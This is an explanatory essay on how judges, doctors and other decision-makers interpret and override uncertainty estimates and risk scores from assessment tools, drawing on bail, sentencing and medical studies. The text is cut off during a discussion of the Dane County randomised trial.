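# Do human decision-makers use the uncertainty estimates in AI assessments of people?

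## What an uncertainty estimate about a person says, and what using it would look like

Courts, lenders, hospitals and employers use software to assess people. It takes recorded facts about a person, such as age, income, test results or past convictions, and returns a prediction, usually a probability or a category that stands for one. In most of these places the prediction is only advice, and a judge, loan officer, doctor or recruiter makes the decision. Some systems add an uncertainty estimate, meaning any statement of how sure the system is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view that this helps an expert make better use of the prediction. Whether it helps depends on what the expert does with the estimate.

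Uncertainty estimates come in several forms, and four people can stand for the main ones.

- A defendant waits for a bail hearing. In the United States the judge may have a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) or from COMPAS, two of the best-known tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review in *Man and Machine*. Such tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or offend again. Say the estimate for this defendant is 40%.
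- An applicant wants a loan. The bank's system recommends refusal, with a confidence score of 80%. A confidence score is a number or label for how likely the system's own answer is to be right.
- A 54-year-old has a serious brain injury. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, run this hypothetical patient through a tool called CRASH. It gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 47.7% to 69.3%. A range is a lower and an upper value around a predicted probability; a confidence interval is one kind.
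- A job candidate has had an odd career. The screening system gives no score and leaves the application to the recruiter. This is abstention, which some authors call deferral or selective prediction.

(There is also the prediction set, a list of possible answers that gets longer when the system is less sure.)

### Risk, doubt about the risk, and the chance of a wrong answer

The defendant's 40%, the patient's range and the loan applicant's 80% can look like three ways of writing down the same thing. They aren't.

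The 40% is the probability of an outcome. If the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, about 40 of every 100 defendants with that estimate will offend if released. Calibration is a minimal standard, because a tool could meet it perfectly by giving every defendant the average reoffending rate, which would not distinguish one defendant from another. Even so, very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report it, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Judges may also not see the probability itself, because tools in use convert it into a category. For example, a 65% probability can be reported as "high risk".

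The range expresses doubt about the probability itself. Some of that doubt comes from having too little data. Riley and colleagues built a model of death after a heart attack twice, once from 40,830 patients and once from a random 500 of them, and then refitted each model to thousands of resampled versions of its data to see how far the predictions moved. For one patient the small model gave a risk of 24% with a range of roughly 8% to 58%. More patients would narrow that. Other doubt survives any number of patients: *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates doubt that more of the same data removes from doubt that only a different source of data removes. If court files never record whether a defendant has somewhere to live, another million files won't help, and somebody has to ask. (Statisticians also dispute whether a range can describe one individual at all.)

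A narrow range does not make the outcome predictable. Even if we knew that the defendant's risk was exactly 40%, we would not know whether the outcome would occur.

The confidence score is different again, because it applies to the system's prediction. A system has a 60% chance of being right if it predicts "no new offence" for our defendant, and also if it predicts "new offence" for someone with a 60% risk. So two people with quite different risks can get the same confidence score. A reader who sees only "60% confident" also cannot tell whether the system has little data or has excellent data on a person whose risk really is close to 50%.

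Uncertainty is harder to interpret when the system recommends an action. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, discuss heart-attack patients who should get aggressive treatment if their risk of dying within 30 days exceeds 2%. For a patient at 3%, "treat" is the right advice, even though 97 of 100 such patients were not going to die. If the recommendation were read as a forecast of death, it would be 97% likely to be wrong. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand and the losses attached to it, and the heart-attack case is a good reason to do so.

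### When a range should change the decision

For the defendant, suppose that detaining someone who would not have offended does 45 units of harm, and releasing someone who then offends does 55. Only the ratio matters. At a risk of *p*, release does 55*p* units of harm on average and detention does 45(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 45/(45 + 55) = 0.45. This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting (here, detaining) does less harm on average than not acting.

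*Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (2017) credits Pauker and Kassirer, writing about medicine in 1980, with observing that a single threshold can represent all the costs. The threshold someone uses also implies how they weigh the outcomes. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that anyone who treats at 2% values a correct treatment at 49 times the harm of a needless one. No dataset can supply that ratio, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe picking the threshold for defendants as a normative matter. Two judges who agree completely about the risk can still disagree about bail.

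| True risk of a new offence | Average cost of release | Average cost of detention | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.5 | 31.5 | Release |
| 40% | 22 | 27 | Release |
| 50% | 27.5 | 22.5 | Detention |

At 40% the judge should release. Suppose the system also reports a range. Its best estimate is still 40%, but the true risk is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. Should the judge hesitate?

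If the judge must decide now, the range does not change the decision. The expected loss from release is 16.5 in one case and 27.5 in the other, which averages to 22, the same as before. The average for detention is still 27. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Decision curve analysis*: someone who has to choose should pick the option with the highest expected utility. Doubt about the estimate matters for a separate question, whether to find out more before deciding.

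If an inquiry into the defendant's circumstances would settle whether the risk is 30% or 50%, and the two are equally likely, the judge would release the defendant at 30%, with an expected loss of 16.5, and detain at 50%, with an expected loss of 22.5. The average loss would fall from 22 to 19.5, so the judge should order the inquiry if the inquiry itself adds a loss of less than 2.5. All the gain comes from the 50% cases, where switching to detention reduces the loss by 5. A judge who could foresee what the defendant will actually do would avoid the whole 22. Most of the uncertainty in a 40% risk would remain after any inquiry into the risk.

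The width of a range is a poor guide to how much an inquiry is worth. If the true risk is either 10% or 40%, the range is wide, but an inquiry is worth nothing because release is the right decision either way. If the true risk is either 42% or 46%, the range is narrow, but the two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so finding out which is true is worth 0.5. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes the same point about patients, noting that a range from 30% to 95% may not matter if every value in it counts as high risk.

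Uncertainty can affect a decision in one other way, by changing the estimate itself. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were 5% or more. Treating the model's fitted values as exact gives a risk of 5.1%. Averaging over all the values that the data make plausible gives 4.7%, so the advice changes to no biopsy. The developers should do this averaging, and a man who sees the corrected 4.7% does not need the range to choose.

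Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimated how much perfect knowledge of each patient's risk would add to a heart-attack model built on 1,000 patients, using the 2% threshold. They measured net benefit, which counts correct treatments minus needless ones, with 49 needless treatments offsetting one correct one. Compared with the better of treating everyone and treating no one, using the model raised net benefit by 0.0006 per patient. Using the correct risks would raise it by 0.0011. The difference is equivalent to about five more correctly treated patients in 10,000, and it would nearly double the gain from the model.

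### When ignoring a range is a mistake

People who are shown a range but given no way to investigate may be right, by the arithmetic, to leave their decisions unchanged. An experiment that finds this result therefore doesn't show that they are irrational. A range is useful when the person can do something with it, and there are three main possibilities.

The human may be able to gather more information, like the judge with the inquiry. Doctors order tests and loan officers ask for documents. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational person who gets AI advice and then decides how much further information to pay for. Leaving aside the cost of that information, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision when the question has only two possible answers, such as whether the defendant will offend, but it can when there are three. In the paper's example,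 a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot, helps mild cases a little, and harms a third group. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip a worthwhile test that they would otherwise have run. The model concerns AI advice in general, but it suggests that uncertainty estimates could be used in diagnosis to keep doctors testing when they would otherwise stop.

The human may also have information that the system lacks. Hullman and colleagues explain that a calibrated probability is all a decision-maker needs if they have no information beyond the system's. A judge who has watched the defendant in court may know more, and trusting the probability over that knowledge can then make the decision worse. The range shows how far the judge's own evidence about the true risk could move the estimate. If true risks of 30% and 50% were equally likely, that evidence would have to favour 50% by more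 than three to one before detention became the better choice. If the range were 38% to 42%, no evidence about which value is correct could justify detention, though evidence from outside the model, such as a threat against a witness, might. Combining one's own judgment with a system's probability is a harder problem in general, and it has been tested mainly with radiologists.

Finally, the human may be able to refer the case to a senior colleague or a panel. A system that abstains makes this kind of referral itself. The calculation is the same as for the inquiry. If the panel can settle the risk, referral is worthwhile when the use of its time counts as a loss of 1, but not when it counts as a loss of 4.

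In principle, an uncertainty estimate can't worsen the decisions of someone who uses it perfectly, because that person can always ignore it, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes. But real people can misread it or give it the wrong weight.

### Overrides, and how to score them

An override is a final human decision that departs from what the system recommended. Overrides can go wrong in two directions.

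Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than it deserves. It shows when people follow wrong advice and make errors they would have avoided alone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps somewhat overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because they compare it with right advice rather than with no advice.

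Automation neglect is the opposite, giving the output less weight than it deserves. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found it among professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Participants in the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave the AI less weight the more confident they were in their own first judgment, which suggests that this confidence is one source of automation neglect.

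Because both errors exist, a single override rate tells us almost nothing. Four measures do better:

- the override rate when the system is right, which should be low;
- the override rate when the system is wrong, which should be high;
- the second rate minus the first, which is zero for someone who overrides at random;
- the accuracy of the final decisions, set against the human alone and the system alone.

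Without the first measure, people can score well by doubting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests of checking that count only the errors caught. Research on AI advice also focuses more on whether people miss errors. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 measured how often people accepted wrong advice and only 8 measured how often they rejected right advice.

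*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects that include skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with a person's own answer, the person overrode it 66% of the time if the AI was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People were therefore only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, with a difference of 14 points between the two rates.

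Their final accuracy follows from the same figures. The AI disagreed with them in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 21 of the 34 cases, and if they had never followed it, in 13. They were right in between 17 and 18. So the advice helped them, but they would have done better on average by always following it.

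Those override rates count only disagreements. Over all cases, the same data give override rates of roughly 18% when the AI was right and 45% when it was wrong, assuming that nobody changed an answer the AI agreed with. The difference nearly doubles because these rates also count right answers that people had reached alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance using only disagreements, because when the person and the AI give the same answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. This definition requires the person's own answer from before they saw the advice, which experiments can collect but court records usually lack.

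Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, because the person deciding doesn't know which is which. A judge who releases every defendant with a known 40% risk will be "wrong" 40% of the time, even though no better choice was available. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two recommendations, and they split the shortfall into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other comes from following it in the wrong cases, which they measure against an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real person did. This split is useful for judging uncertainty estimates because telling people that a system is right 77% of the time can correct how often they follow it,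 but only an estimate that varies from case to case can help them choose when to follow it.

Overrides are harder to score outside the laboratory. If a tool recommends detention and the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have offended, so the recommendation can't be counted as right or wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. They add that a sentencing judge may depart from a tool's advice for reasons unrelated to risk, such as the gravity of the crime, and such an override isn't evidence that the judge misread the number.

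## Ranges around a defendant's risk

We need to know whether a range around a defendant's risk means anything before we ask whether judges use it. Three psychologists have argued that the range for a single defendant is so wide that it makes the assessment useless. Most of their statistics are wrong, but the mistakes are instructive and some of their underlying concerns are sound.

### Can one person's risk have a margin of error?

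The dispute concerns actuarial risk tools, which score a person on a fixed list of items and report how often earlier people with similar scores reoffended. One of them, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, has nine risk categories based on the records of 618 violent offenders. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people, or 35%, committed another violent act. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke published two ranges for each category. For the fifth, the range was 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual in it. They concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) go through the calculations and note that the argument, if it worked, would also count against predictions in medicine, insurance and lending.

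Both ranges come from a formula that Wilson published in 1927. It uses only a proportion and the number of people the proportion is based on. It gives a 95% range, meaning that the method captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. If the defendant's 40% risk comes from 100 earlier defendants with the same score, 40 of whom reoffended, the formula gives a range of 31% to 50%. The table adds the ranges for other numbers of defendants.

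| Earlier defendants with this score | Number who reoffended | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 37% to 43% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 4% to 92% |

Hart and his co-authors got their individual ranges from the kind of calculation in the last row, which uses a sample size of one, matching the single defendant before the court. But the sample size in the formula is the number of people who supplied the evidence, and that remains 100 when the court asks about only one person. The last row also requires four tenths of a person to reoffend, which Imrey and Dawid consider impossible in real life.

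The formula is also unreliable for a genuine sample of one. It gives a 95% range of 0% to 79% if that person does not reoffend, and 21% to 100% if they do. If the true risk is 20%, only the first range contains it. The person has an 80% chance of not reoffending, so the supposed 95% range is right only 80% of the time.

Hart and his co-authors illustrated their method with a card game, and I think the game shows the problem better than the formula does.

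Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, retells the example as a card game. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning a deal is 75%. For a single deal, the method gives a range of 12% to 99%, but anyone who knows what is in a pack of cards is certain of the 75%. To get that range, the player would have to ignore what is in the pack and estimate the chance from one drawn card that was a quarter diamond, which is impossible.

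A range that must contain the outcome itself 95% of the time doesn't help measure how unpredictable a defendant's behaviour is, which may have been the aim. The defendant either reoffends or doesn't, so the range has to run from 0% to 100% whenever the risk is between 5% and 95%. A tool that reliably separated defendants with a 10% risk from those with a 90% risk would be useful to courts, but both groups would still get a range of 0% to 100%.

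Or perhaps they meant that people with the same score have different risks. Their risks surely differ, but we can't tell from the data by how much. Imrey and Dawid imagine two populations in which 60% of people reoffend. In one, everyone's risk is 60%. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If we follow two people from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, the chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. Following thousands of people wouldn't help, because each person supplies only one outcome.

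Observing people repeatedly would distinguish the two populations. If each person were certain either to offend or not to, everyone would offend in all of five periods or in none. If everyone had a 60% risk in each period, only about 9% of people would show either pattern. Researchers can make repeated observations of migraines or epileptic seizures, but a court cannot release a violent offender five times to see how often he reoffends. Imrey and Dawid conclude that no method can produce a range for an individual's own risk from data of this kind.

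### What survives of the critique

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, had raised the objection about samples of one soon after the original article. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, conceded some of the criticisms but said the tool developers' use of unsuitable statistics had forced their approach. They kept their conclusion, arguing that if the margins of error for individuals are not large, they are unknown or incalculable, which is no better for anyone who wants to use these tests responsibly.

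In *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, Hart and Cooke (2013) tried again with a new tool they built from follow-up data on 90 sex offenders. The individual ranges were again very wide. Imrey and Dawid read the published code and found that it calculates ordinary group ranges for people who share a score. These ranges were wide because Hart and Cooke fitted four variables to data with only 16 reoffenders, and more data would narrow them.

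The two sides agree that the range around an individual's own risk is incalculable, but they disagree about what follows. Imrey and Dawid point out that if courts insisted on such a range, they would have to give up every kind of risk assessment, because a clinician who interviews the defendant can't supply one either. Mossman and Sellke add that if a court knows only a defendant's category, unspecified differences between him and the others in it are no reason to treat him differently.

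Mossman makes the same point with pennies. Two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether the next one drawn from a jar comes from the Denver mint. After 618 draws, the counts of Denver pennies match the counts of reoffenders in the nine categories of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. In the fourth jar, 19 of 111 draws were Denver pennies, so a ticket that pays a dollar for a Denver penny is worth about 17 cents. The sample-of-one method gives a range of 1% to 86% for the next penny. A sister who concluded from this range that she knew almost nothing, and paid 50 cents for the ticket, would lose about 33 cents per ticket on average.

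Judges sometimes know more about a defendant than the risk group the tool assigns. Imrey and Dawid doubt that anyone would want a court to ignore a physical incapacity because the tool doesn't record it. Such knowledge is a reason to change the estimate for that defendant, but a wide range around the estimate doesn't give the judge that knowledge.

The criticism of the group ranges holds up better. The top category of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide contains nine people, all of whom reoffended, and Wilson's formula gives it a range of 70% to 100%. The ranges overlap so much that Hart and his co-authors could distinguish only three levels of risk among the nine categories. Imrey and Dawid distinguished five by fitting one curve through all the categories, so that the estimate for each also drew on data from its neighbours. This narrowed the range for the lowest category, which has 11 people,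 from 0%–26% to 2%–6%. But the narrower ranges are reliable only if the curve fits well, and it puts the top category at 76% to 89%, although all nine people in it reoffended.

None of these ranges accounts for doubt about whether the earlier offenders are a good guide to people in this place and at this time, which may matter more in court. Mossman notes that reoffending rates for the same score differ between locations, and Imrey and Dawid warn that tools can go out of date as violence rises or falls. Two tools can also disagree about the same person. *On Individual Risk* (2014) lists violence-risk software alongside television weather forecasters, who give different probabilities of rain for the same day. A range that reflects only the size of one tool's sample does not account for differences between places, times or tools.

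It still makes sense to report a range with a defendant's score if everyone reads the range as describing the group of people with that score. Imrey and Dawid blame much of the confusion on phrases such as "her risk", which suggest that the number describes something inside the defendant. Mossman and Sellke explain that the group range is useful because, if the decision threshold is outside it, knowing the group's true rate would probably not change the decision. The 45% threshold used earlier is outside the range from 1,000 defendants (37% to 43%) but inside the range from 100 defendants (31% to 50%).

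### Court professionals shown a range

Some tools report ranges for groups of people. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes one that sorts people into six groups, with reoffending rates from about 5% to about 30% and a confidence interval for each. In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025) tested whether a range affects decisions about release before trial. They gave written cases to 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence attorneys across the United States. They randomly assigned participants to see either a single probability of 30%, 40% or 50%, or a range of 30% to 50%.

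The presentation did not affect their decisions. Rodriguez and colleagues also examined whether the violence of the alleged offence changed its effect, but their abstract gives only the overall result, with no separate figures for violent charges and no comparison of 30% with 50%.

Interpreting the study depends on comparing decisions at 30% with decisions at 50%. As in the bail example, someone who must decide at once can treat the range as 40%. But 30% and 50% should lead to different decisions for anyone whose threshold is between them, which would be one participant in five if thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the two numbers led to the same decisions, participants may not have been using the number at all, and a range around it would probably not have mattered. If 50% led to more detention than 30%, participants were using the number, and ignoring the range may have been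 sensible. The reported result compares single values with a range, and is consistent with both possibilities.

Participants described either interpreting the value subjectively or creating their own criteria for risk. That could cover both a prosecutor who misreads 40% as meaning that the defendant will probably offend and one who understands the figure but has a low threshold and thinks it too high for release. Rodriguez and colleagues call for more training in interpreting risk information, which could correct the misreading but could not settle what the threshold should be.

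The study was also too small to rule out moderate effects. If about 75 people saw each of the four versions and each made one yes-or-no decision, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be about plus or minus 16 percentage points. Evenly spread thresholds would produce a 20-point difference, between 30% and 50%, and even that would reach statistical significance only about seven times in ten. To detect a 5-point difference reliably, a study would need roughly 1,600 people per version.

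Experiments with written cases could also miss judges who would respond to a range by asking for more information, because a defendant on paper usually can't answer questions and the experiment may offer only release or detention. It is harder to tell whether the other differences from a real hearing make a range look more or less influential than it is. A number may stand out more in a short written case than in a crowded courtroom, which would exaggerate its effect. But fear of blame might make a real judge pay more attention to the upper end of a range, and nobody will blame a participant for releasing an imaginary defendant who goes on to hurt someone.

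### Probabilities, frequencies and risk labels

*The Communication of Risk to Legal Decision-Makers* (2024) notes that few studies have examined how judges, juries and others in the legal system interpret risk information. The other experiments described here do not compare a range with a single value, but they show whether the number and its wording matter.

*Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias* reports an experiment in which 246 pretrial court actors made recommendations on written cases. The cases varied in the framing of the assessment (chance of success or of failure), its format (a probability or a frequency, such as 40% or 40 out of 100), the level of risk (low or high), and the person's race (Black or White). Neither the framing nor the format affected recommendations overall.

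The risk level affected participants' recommendations only when the defendant was White. In that case, participants shown a high risk were more likely than those shown a low risk to recommend release with conditions rather than without them. At least some participants were therefore using the assessment, which makes the lack of a format effect more informative than if they had all ignored it. For Black defendants, though, the assessment may have had little influence for a better format to improve. Each combination of race and risk level had only about 60 participants, so the size of the racial difference is uncertain.

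Labels such as "high risk" introduce a different problem, because each reader has to decide what probability the label means. *What's Risk Got to Do With It* (2023) asked 309 juvenile court judges and probation staff about a young person arrested for the first time. The case described the person's risk as low, moderate, high or very high. Participants estimated the chance of another offence within a year, then said how likely they would be to order or recommend placement away from home.

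Higher labels led to higher estimates, and participants who gave higher estimates were more willing to order placement. Yet there was no simple, significant relationship between the label and placement. This can happen because participants applied their own interpretations of the categories. If one judge takes "high" to mean 40% and another takes it to mean 75%, the label explains only part of what each believes, and even less of what each does. The link between estimates and placement is weaker evidence than the link between labels and estimates, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but not the estimates. A judge who already favours placement may give a higher estimate to match. Unlike in the pretrial experiment, the young person's race did not change the pattern.

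Jurors also take risk labels to mean a higher risk than the labels stand for. US federal law and the laws of 20 states allow some sex offenders to be confined indefinitely after they have served their sentences, and jurors usually decide these cases. *'He seems odd'* (2021) describes an experiment by Varela and colleagues with 211 prospective jurors. Some read that a man was "high risk" on a tool called Static-99R. Others read that 31.2% of men with his score were rearrested for a sexual offence within five years. Both descriptions came from the same score, but jurors who saw the label rated his risk considerably higher, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The wording made no significant difference for a low-risk score.

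Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, found something similar among 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Participants severely overestimated the defendant's likelihood of violence when the expert said only "medium risk" or described only the interventions he needed. Their estimates were lower when the expert gave a recidivism rate. Adding examples of base rates or visual aids to the rate had no further effect. Beliefs about the defendant differed between the formats, but sentencing and release decisions did not. Part of this gap is expected, because a changed belief alters a decision only if it crosses the juror's threshold. The study could also easily have missed a modest effect on decisions, since the 155 people were spread over several formats.

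*'He seems odd'* also reports its own experiment, with 427 mock jurors recruited online. Some read about an offender who had been a bank manager, volunteered at a homeless shelter and played the organ in church. Others read about a man who had worked briefly as a janitor and whose neighbour called him odd. None of these details predicts sexual reoffending, but jurors rated the second man's risk higher. After they saw the Static-99R estimate, the difference was no longer significant. Even then, 100 of the 427 gave estimates so far above the median that the researchers' rule would have excluded them as outliers, but the researchers kept them because there were so many.

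## How judges and child-protection workers override risk tools in use

Courts choose how to present a risk score, and most give judges less information than participants had in the experiments on ranges.

### What a judge sees

In one large mid-Atlantic city, bail judges get a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report gives no probability or uncertainty range. Software turns the scores into a recommendation of unconditional release, release with regular check-ins, or detention, and it recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrests. The report also lists facts that the tool does not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant has a phone, and any warning from the pretrial services officer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang,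 2023) describes this report and analyses 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided with it.

The PSA is a similar tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that it adds up points for nine factors, with the weights rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Its two main scores also run from 1 to 6.

Virginia gives its sentencing judges no statistical information about an offender's chance of reoffending. If a nonviolent offender scores below a cut-off, the cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which means diversion from jail or prison. The exact score is further back in the paperwork, and it only ranks offenders against one another. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, note that scores in most places also lack this statistical information.

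Many courts couldn't just add a probability, because few validation studies check calibration. Most report how well the tool ranks people, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gets 50%. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 64% to 73% for six pretrial tools. But a tool could state double the true risk for everyone and still have the same AUC as one that stated the risk correctly.

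The missing probability matters a great deal in the mid-Atlantic city. The figures in Angelova and colleagues imply that about 29% of the defendants whom judges released against a detention recommendation missed court or had a new arrest, compared with about 14% of those released in line with the tool's advice. A judge with the 45% threshold from the earlier bail example might well release most defendants whom the tool recommends detaining, but would need to know their risk to make that decision.

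### How often judges override

Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, point out that states have made these tools advisory, so much depends on the judge. Researchers have measured overrides in four places, including Kentucky and Virginia (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018) and Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

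| Place | What the tool or policy recommends | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Release without money bail for low and moderate risk | About two-thirds, for the median judge |
| Virginia | Diversion from jail or prison for low risk | 56% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Detention | 54% |
| Dane County | A signature bond or cash bail | About 30% |

These courts can't be reliably ranked by how much they distrust their tools. A Kentucky judge who sets money bail has overridden the default even if the defendant pays and goes home the same day. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants could therefore rise from 63% to 67% even though the typical judge rejected the default most of the time. Use of the tool also varied by region. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites earlier work by Stevenson showing that Kentucky judges'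 use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply as official support faded. None of these Kentucky figures shows whether the overrides were right.

Judges often override the tools, but the recommendations still influence their decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates drop by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switches from release to detention. In Virginia, offenders who just qualified for the diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than offenders who just missed it.

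The recommendation also influences judges separately from the prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not get an explicit recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for making a particular decision. If so, printing an uncertainty range beside "release" or "detain" might not matter much, because the judge could still be blamed just as much for departing from the recommendation.

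### The outcomes nobody observes

The selective-labels problem mentioned earlier makes it hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions, because we see outcomes only for the people whom judges released. Suppose a tool would release 80 of 100 defendants. A judge also releases 80, but detains ten of the tool's choices and releases ten other defendants instead. We can see how all 80 of the judge's choices behaved, but only 70 of the tool's, because the other ten were in jail.

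A simple fix is to assume that those ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Stevenson and Doleac did this in their Virginia simulations and acknowledged the limitation. The assumption fails if the judge had a good reason for the swap, for example if the ten had threatened witnesses and so were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested.

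Angelova and colleagues calculated how much the missing outcomes could matter by assuming first that no detained defendant would have misbehaved, and then that all would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

To narrow this down, the researchers use the fact that a defendant's judge depends largely on who is on shift, so all the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their results show roughly how that whole group behaves, including the people a stricter judge would have detained. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers plot misconduct against release rates across judges and extend the line to 100% release. They then compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so that being stricter or more lenient than the tool doesn't in itself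 count as an error.

On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if judges had released the same number of people in order of their scores. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the finding that most judges do worse than the tool, which held up under several other methods of estimation. Its margin of error runs from about 41% to 97%, and it oddly implies that the judges detained safer people than they released. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, but extrapolation puts the rate at 14.7% if everyone were released. For both to be true, the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released. But if the 14.7%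 is two points too low, that rate rises to about 20%.

### Good and bad reasons to override

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges were more likely to detain against the tool's advice if a defendant had more prior arrests, was on probation or parole, was homeless, or had no phone. They were more likely to release against its advice if the defendant had a shorter record or faced a drug or traffic charge.

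The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and treated the facts it uses in much the same way. The difference seems to come from how they used other information. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. And they overreacted when an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rates fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly moved.

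These judges usually decide from the report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes, and they typically don't question the defendant. They would therefore have little chance to find out more if the report showed a range. They also get poor feedback on their decisions, because when a released defendant is arrested again, a different judge usually hears the new case.

Virginia judges' overrides look more like a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing. The state's risk score adds 13 points for being under 30 and nine for five or more previous spells in jail or prison. But Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to grant diversion to defendants under 23 than to older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Courts have long treated young offenders as less to blame. Judges were also more lenient with women and unemployed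 people.

Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether judges were correcting the tool's mistakes. They built a second risk score from a wider set of records, and it did not predict who got diversion once they accounted for the official score. So judges were apparently not picking up on recorded risks that the tool had missed, although they may have known things that were in no record. Mercy doesn't fully explain the judges' decisions either, since the study's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) shows that Black defendants got sentences about 13% longer than other defendants with the same scores, recommended sentence and judge.

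In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been locked up, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. Whether the overrides made things better or worse therefore depends on how one weighs prison against crime.

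The tool also predicted poorly, with an AUC of 58%. The second score used more data and a more flexible method but reached only 59%. Most of the uncertainty about these offenders would have remained however well the state had built its tool.

The Dane County trial is the cleanest test of whether showing judges a score helps, because it randomized whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in each of 1,891 cases. Judges there choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no money up front.

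Random assignment partly solves the selective-labels problem because it makes the two groups of defendants alike. The same share of each group would therefore stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges who see the PSA give signature bonds to fewer of the defendants who would stay out of trouble, they must impose needless cash bail on more of them, although nobody can tell which ones.

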